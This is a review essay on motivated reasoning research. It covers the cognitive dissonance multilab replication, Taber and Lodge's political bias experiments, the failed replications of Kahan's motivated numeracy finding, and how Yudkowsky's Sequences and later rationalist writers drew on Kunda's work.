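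At most of the laboratories, experimenters told students that their university was considering a large tuition increase. One group had to write arguments for the increase. A second group wrote the same kind of arguments after the experimenter reminded them that they could refuse. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies the university should look into. According to the usual theory, people who freely argue for something they oppose cannot blame anyone else, so they should feel more dissonance and change their attitudes more than people who had to do it.

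After exclusions, the main analysis covered 3,822 people. On a scale from 1 to 9, where higher numbers meant more support for the increase, the average was 2.60 among those who had a choice and 2.66 among those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the one predicted. People who received the reminder did feel considerably freer to decline. Writing the essay also had an effect, since those who wrote about other policies averaged 2.14, about a quarter of a standard deviation below the people who had freely argued for the increase.

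Researchers disagree about what this remaining effect means. Willem Sleegers, one of the lead authors, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that it tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. But people may simply persuade themselves by spending five minutes listing reasons for higher fees. That would resemble the bias Kunda thought a question could produce, except that here the experimenter chose which side people had to find reasons for.

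Vaidis and colleagues found that students who argued for the fee increase felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other policies. But among students who had freely argued for it, those who felt worse supported the increase less. If discomfort had changed their minds, one might expect the opposite. However, the students most opposed to higher fees may have felt the worst and also been the least likely to change their minds.

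The result weakens two of Kunda's arguments, both of which relied on the effect of free choice. The first was that people in dissonance experiments want to avoid concluding that they have been foolish. The second was that anchoring, in which a person's answer drifts towards a position they have just considered, could not be the whole explanation, because people who had no choice did not change their attitudes. In the replication, people without a choice changed their attitudes just as much as people with one.

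Vaidis and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on arousal, so that part of Kunda's case has not failed a test. But it rests on studies of the same kind and about the same size. The tranquilliser study and the main study of misattributed agitation each had about ten people per condition. In *When Replication Fails*, their reply to critics, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) list 103 earlier studies that used this kind of essay. They calculate that an experiment comparing two groups needs 86 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology. None of the earlier studies was that large, and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance for any of them.

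Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones object that the replication never created a proper low-choice group. Students who had to write the essay rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues agree that the rating was higher than in most earlier studies, but found nine with even higher ratings whose authors still reported support for the theory. The critics also suggest that students may have blamed their unease on the pandemic, during which most of the laboratories ran the experiment. Sleegers and colleagues answer that blaming the pandemic should have removed the effect of writing the essay as well.

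Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data by how free the students said they felt instead of which group they were in. Students who argued for the unpopular policy moved towards it only if they reported feeling very free. The theory predicts this, but the result is a correlation, and the students were not randomly assigned to feel free. Sleegers and colleagues point out that people with strong opinions might feel less free when writing against them and also be less likely to change them. They conclude that this way of testing dissonance theory is unreliable, and that a theory whose effects depend on so many conditions should specify them in advance, but they do not claim to have disproved it.

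### Measuring wishes and beliefs separately

Most recent research on motivated reasoning concerns politics, where it is even harder to separate what people want from what they expect. People who support a policy usually also believe that it works, so a favourable study fits both. Hutmacher and colleagues cite Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand's 2020 critique of the standard experimental designs as part of this debate. An experimenter can randomly assign readers a study with results for or against gun control, but cannot randomly assign their politics. If liberals rate the favourable study more highly, the experiment shows that the study's result affected their judgment, but not whether this was because they liked the result or because they found it believable.

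One response is to ask people about both their wishes and their expectations. In a 2024 study that Hutmacher and colleagues describe, Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto asked participants whether they thought a policy was effective and, separately, whether they supported it. Participants then rated the methods of an invented study of the policy, some knowing its results and others not. The ratings from those who didn't know the results showed how good the methods seemed without a result to like or dislike, a baseline most such experiments lack. Celniker and Ditto found that wishes and prior beliefs each contributed to the bias.

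This is more direct evidence than the capital punishment experiment could provide, because it allows for people who want a policy they doubt will work, or oppose one they think would. But asking separate questions may not fully distinguish the influence of wishes from that of expectations. Hutmacher and colleagues note that people may say a policy works because they want it to, or want it because they sincerely believe it works. Celniker and Ditto also measured wishes their participants already had, so supporters and opponents may have differed in other ways.

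Experimenters can avoid the prior-belief objection by creating the wish themselves, as Klein and Kunda did when they randomly assigned people to play a trivia game with or against the same man. Their experiment answers the objection better than the caffeine study or the experiments on arousal do. However, it does not rule out Kunda's own suggestion, because the man's partners may have asked themselves whether he was good at history, while his opponents may have asked whether he was just lucky.

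## What the Sequences and later rationalist writing took from this research

Yudkowsky published his main essays on motivated reasoning in 2007, 17 years after Kunda's article, and drew on other researchers for the psychology. The only note in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* cites *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge. *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* starts from a distinction that Yudkowsky credits to Thomas Gilovich, whose study of sports fans Kunda had reviewed. *The Bottom Line* and *Rationalization* contain more of Yudkowsky's own thinking. All four essays belong to the sequence *Against Rationalization*, and none cites Kunda.

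Rob Bensinger doesn't cite Kunda either in *Biases*, his introduction to the book edition of the Sequences, although he lists motivated reasoning as a main subject of the second of the book's six parts. The book collects hundreds of essays, so her name may appear elsewhere in it. Her ideas still reached Yudkowsky's readers indirectly through Taber and Lodge, who credit her with their starting premise that all reasoning is motivated. They contrast accuracy goals with what they call partisan goals, which lead people to defend a conclusion they already hold.

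### Taber and Lodge's experiments

Taber and Lodge ran two experiments with students on introductory politics courses at Stony Brook University, 126 in the first and 136 in the second. The students gave their views on affirmative action and gun control and took a 17-item test of political knowledge. On one issue, they chose eight of 16 arguments to read, knowing only which organisation each came from. On the other, they rated the strength of four arguments for each side. Taber and Lodge told the students to be even-handed and that they would have to explain the issue to other students, which should have strengthened their wish to be accurate.

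Many students favoured their own side anyway. Among the most knowledgeable third, 70 to 75% of the arguments they chose came from groups they agreed with. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control, for example, read an average of six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side. Knowledgeable students also rated arguments for their own side as stronger, and spent 25 to 50% longer on those they disagreed with. In the second experiment, students wrote down their thoughts about some of the arguments. They wrote more about arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of it was critical. Among those who rated arguments about affirmative action, the views of the most knowledgeable third became about 27% more extreme, although all of them had read the same balanced set.

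Yudkowsky lists six predictions and says that Taber and Lodge confirmed them. The predictions were that people rate arguments for their own side as stronger, work harder to refute the other side's, and prefer sources they agree with, that reading both sides makes their views more extreme, and that all these effects are stronger in people who have strong opinions and in those who know a lot about politics. He describes the predictions accurately, but the results were more mixed. The students as a whole took only a second or two longer to read unwelcome arguments, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .068). Views became more extreme mainly among students who were knowledgeable, held strong opinions or had been most biased in the earlier tasks, and Taber and Lodge counted some of these results as significant at a looser threshold than usual.

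The evidence that knowledge increases bias was also uneven. In the first experiment, the least knowledgeable third of students were at least as biased as the most knowledgeable third when rating arguments about gun control. In the second, the knowledgeable students were more biased on gun control, but the difference was only marginally significant. The ratings clearly supported the prediction only for affirmative action. Each third contained about 20 people.

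Yudkowsky also leaves out Taber and Lodge's doubts about whether the students were being irrational. They thought it could be reasonable to trust a carefully considered opinion over a new argument, especially an argument from political opponents. Their experiments could not show where reasonable scepticism ends and bias begins, or separate the effects of wishes from those of prior beliefs.

The main claim of Yudkowsky's essay, that learning about biases can make people reason worse, goes beyond anything Taber and Lodge tested. They measured political knowledge, with questions such as what proportion of Congress it takes to override a presidential veto. Yudkowsky's evidence comes from people he has known. His main example is a man who learned that experts are overconfident, used this to dismiss their forecasts, and then made an elaborate forecast of his own. Yudkowsky also told him that people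 work hard to refute unwelcome arguments, and that clever people are especially good at it. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of arguing cleverly without pointing out any flaw in his argument. Yudkowsky calls this kind of reply a "Fully General Counterargument", because it works equally well against any conclusion. The story illustrates the danger, but it doesn't show how common it is, or whether people who learn about biases reason worse on the whole.

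Bensinger supports the warning with a 2012 study by Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich on the bias blind spot, people's tendency to see biases in others more readily than in themselves. Bensinger describes this blind spot as especially severe among intelligent people. But someone can underestimate their own biases without being more biased than other people.

### Does skill at reasoning make the bias worse?

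The best-known evidence that ability increases political bias comes from Dan Kahan's research on numeracy, or skill with numbers. A LessWrong user shared it in September 2013 by posting a link titled "Study demonstrates politically motivated innumeracy", according to GreaterWrong's *Motivated Reasoning* page. The journal version, *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, by Kahan, Peters and colleagues, appeared in 2017.

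Participants had to interpret a table that was easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example with invented figures. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. The figures favour gun control, because crime rose in 75% of the cities with it and 84% of those without. Many people instead compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime.

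When Kahan and colleagues presented such figures as the results of a skin treatment, numerate people did much better than others. When they presented the same figures as the results of a gun ban, people's answers tended to follow their politics, and the most numerate were the most divided. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively. They may accept the quick answer if they like it, but work out the percentages if they don't.

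Other researchers have mostly failed to repeat this finding. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one successful independent replication, in Australia, against six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures was *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, by Ballarini and Sloman (2017). They found that people favoured their own side, but did not find that numerate people did so more than others. When they made participants consider competing interpretations of the figures before answering, numerate people were more likely than others to choose the correct one even if it contradicted their beliefs.

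Kahan objected that this was not a true replication, because the sample differed from his in size and in range of numeracy and political views. In emails published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), one of the two researchers agreed that they should have called it a "conceptual replication" and could have used a larger sample with more conservatives.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet this kind of objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, about twice as many as in the original study. One of the original authors had confirmed beforehand that the panel was suitable. Each participant interpreted a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. People were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people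 did better, by almost exactly the same margin whether or not the right answer suited their politics. On gun control, the topic Kahan had used, political bias was clear among the less numerate half and close to zero among the more numerate half. This is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, though the test for it did not reach significance.

Stagnaro and colleagues also asked participants what they already believed about the policy. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, pointed out that studies like Kahan's often fail to separate political identity from prior beliefs, so able people might simply be relying more on what they already think. Stagnaro and colleagues found no sign that able people did this either. Even after adjusting for prior beliefs, they found that people were 8 points more likely to be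 right when the answer suited their politics.

A 2024 study, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, also found that people favoured evidence that suited their attitudes. Numeracy did not significantly change this, but the data were too weak to rule out an effect. So there is much better evidence that people favour answers that suit their politics than that numeracy makes them do it more. These studies do not directly test Taber and Lodge's finding, though, because numeracy is not the same as political knowledge. Someone who knows many facts about gun control has more material for an argument, whether or not they are good with numbers.

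### When to stop looking

As Yudkowsky reports it, Gilovich's distinction is that people ask whether the evidence allows them to believe something they want to believe, but whether it compels them to believe something they don't. Most evidence is strong enough to allow a belief but too weak to compel one, so two people who read the same report can each keep the opinion they prefer. The first question is close to Kunda's justification constraint, since even people who want to believe something need some evidence that permits it.

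In *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, Yudkowsky applies the idea to deciding when to stop searching. Unlike a subject given all the facts in an experiment, someone buying a house has to decide how many to look at. A buyer who loves a house may stop looking before checking whether it floods. A buyer who dislikes the only house they can afford may keep asking to see more. Yudkowsky calls these motivated stopping and motivated continuation. His example of continuation is the statistician R. A. Fisher, who insisted that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. Fisher smoked and worked as a consultant for tobacco firms, and Yudkowsky suggests that this may have given him a hidden motive to call for more evidence.

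Yudkowsky presents this as his own suggestion and cites no experiment for it, but Ditto and Lopez had observed much the same behaviour in 1992, in their experiments with the test strip and the cards. Yudkowsky adds a practical test based on how hard the remaining evidence is to get. He advises people to suspect themselves if they stop at a comfortable conclusion when they could check it with a quick search, or if they postpone an uncomfortable one until they have evidence that they know they cannot get soon. People also stop early because they are tired or careless, so the test can reveal an inadequate search without showing that a wish caused it, though that may be enough for someone deciding whether to look further.

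### The clever arguer

*The Bottom Line* describes an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The boxes carry signs that serve as clues, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes that contain diamonds. The owners bid to hire a clever arguer, who will try to persuade buyers that the winner's box contains the diamond. The owner of box B bids more. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B and leaves out the rest. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs on both boxes, works out what they imply, and only then writes that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond.

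Yudkowsky argues that the inquirer's number carries information about the diamond because the inquirer would have written a different number if the signs had been different. The arguer would have written the same sentence whatever the signs were. If the owners know nothing about what their boxes contain, the arguer will name the right box in about half of such auctions, however many reasons he lists.

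Yudkowsky is questioning how far to trust the arguer's conclusion, but the individual reasons may still be good evidence. The blue stamp is there, and a buyer who allows for what the arguer has left out can learn something from it. At the end of the essay, he remarks that if the world's cleverest arguer points out that the Sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

He then applies the argument to a person's own thinking. A driver whose brakes squeal, and who doesn't want to pay for repairs, can look for reasons to think the car is fine, but finding more reasons won't make the brakes work. The driver's safety depends on how they decided what to look for, and here they were really following a rule of never repairing anything expensive.

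In *Rationalization*, Yudkowsky writes that rational thinking runs forward from evidence to conclusion, while rationalization runs backward from a conclusion to the evidence that supports it. He connects this to the rule of probability that people should not expect a search for evidence to move their belief in a particular direction. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a box contains a diamond, and is about to examine a sign that is equally likely to raise this to 80% or lower it to 20%. The average of the two is still 50%. If they know in advance that they will end up at 80%, either they should already believe it at 80% or they are not really testing the idea.

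### How this differs from Kunda's account

The clever arguer will write something above the bottom line however poor the evidence is. Kunda's reasoners, by contrast, give up a conclusion they cannot justify, so their search, though one-sided, still helps to decide what they believe.

This affects how much we can learn from their belief. Suppose 100 people each own a sealed box and want to believe it contains a diamond, and 50 of the boxes do. Each owner looks for favourable signs and believes in the diamond only if they can make a respectable case. Suppose 45 of the 50 owners with diamonds succeed, as do 30 of the 50 with empty boxes, because favourable signs sometimes appear on empty boxes too. Then 75 people believe they have a diamond, and 45 of them, or 60%, are right. That is better than the arguer's 50%, but much worse than the owners probably think. If they were ingenious enough to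 make a case for 45 of the empty boxes instead of 30, their belief would be no more reliable than the arguer's.

Yudkowsky's argument about evidence concerns how reliable a conclusion is, given the process that produced it. It doesn't depend on Kunda's account of how people think, and it would hold even if nobody reasoned like the clever arguer. Kunda asked what that process is in real people, and Yudkowsky's principle can accommodate her answer. He writes that what matters is "whichever algorithm actually writes the bottom line", and for Kunda's reasoners that algorithm includes a search that can fail.

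Yudkowsky's examples simplify Kunda's findings. He divides thinkers into a curious inquirer and a hired arguer, and in *Rationalization* he describes the conclusion as already known and fixed. Most of the people in Kunda's review were somewhere in between. The arguer also knows what he is doing, whereas Kunda's reasoners sincerely believe they have been fair. Readers who check their own thinking for a conclusion written in advance may remember being willing to change their minds and wrongly decide that their reasoning was unbiased.

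### Arguing with a conclusion in mind

The LessWrong user gRR objected in *Against the Bottom Line* that people cannot argue without a conclusion in mind, because they would have no direction. gRR described reaching a conclusion by intuition, then looking for reasons to support it, and then checking whether those reasons hold up. gRR thought bias was most harmful at the checking stage, where people stop too early or keep repairing the case for the conclusion they like without doing the same for the alternatives.

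Several people replied that a conclusion one is still willing to abandon is not a bottom line in Yudkowsky's sense. If the check can change the answer, it is part of the process that produces it, and one can still ask how reliable the whole process is. gRR accepted this. The reply preserves Yudkowsky's principle but makes it harder to use, since people often can't tell whether they are willing to abandon a conclusion until they meet a good reason to.

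Another commenter raised the case of mathematics, where a proof is no less valid because someone set out to find it. The answer was that a failed search is informative too. If Bob wants to prove a theorem and searches hard without finding a proof, others should become less confident that the theorem is true. This works when others know that Bob looked and can recognise a bad proof. In politics or private life, people seldom report the arguments they failed to find, and a weak argument is easier to pass off as a good one.

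One commenter described making a decision much as Kunda's theory would predict. They picked one of two options almost at random and spent hours defending it to imagined family and colleagues. This became so difficult that they tried defending the other option, found it easier to justify, and chose it instead. They also noticed that imagining their family's objections pushed them towards whichever choice seemed least shameful. Imagining an audience can make people give up a weak case, but the case they settle on depends on whom they imagine.

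### Later rationalist writers

Julia Galef, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, keeps both of Kunda's categories in *The Scout Mindset* (2021). She compares directional reasoning to a soldier defending a position, and reasoning aimed at accuracy to a scout making a map. She also repeats Gilovich's two questions, which she phrases as "Can I believe it?" and "Must I believe it?"

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried in 2022 to explain why wishes affect beliefs. *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* starts from the idea that the brain learns to repeat actions that turn out better than expected and avoid those that turn out worse. This works well for deciding where to walk, but it would be disastrous for vision, because seeing a lion is unpleasant and the brain would learn to stop recognising lions. Alexander suggests that the brain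 regions that handle perception therefore don't learn this way, but that thinking about taxes or politics may rely partly on regions that do. Someone who feels dread whenever they open their accounts would then gradually learn not to open them.

Alexander calls the idea speculative and offers no experiments. The idea fits cases in which people avoid finding something out, which Kunda's theory hardly covers. It is less helpful in explaining why Ditto and Lopez's participants kept watching a test strip that showed a bad result, although they may have been hoping for a better one. It also gives no special role to people's need for a presentable case, though Alexander mentions that the brain might learn to make excuses.

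The philosopher Kevin Dorst takes a more favourable view, as shown by the title of his 2023 post "Rationalization Maximizes Expected Value", which is listed on LessWrong's *Motivated Reasoning* page. Expected value is a standard for choosing actions, and a habit can meet it without making anyone's beliefs more accurate. Yudkowsky objects in *Rationalization* that rationalizing does not make beliefs more accurate, so the two claims do not necessarily conflict.

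LessWrong defines motivated reasoning as mental processes that "lead to desired conclusions regardless of the veracity of those conclusions". Like most psychologists now, the site leaves out reasoning that aims at accuracy. But the word "regardless" also removes Kunda's justification constraint, under which the facts limit what people can persuade themselves to believe.

*Motivated Reasoning as Bias*, posted on LessWrong in August 2025, discusses Kunda directly and recommends her article. It explains her two kinds of goal, accuracy and directional, and proposes that directional reasoning is a bias because it systematically leads people away from the truth. It distinguishes this from confirmation bias, which it places under accuracy goals because the students who tried to work out Wason's number rule had no reason to want a particular answer.

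The post is right that confirmation bias does not require a directional goal. But confirmation bias is not limited to accuracy goals either, because the term describes how people treat evidence, whatever their goal. Kunda suggested that a wish might work through confirmation bias by determining which question a person asks. A directional goal can therefore produce a bias, but it is not itself one, since Kunda also gave examples in which a wish may have improved people's reasoning, such as that of the "lawyers" in the taxicab problem.
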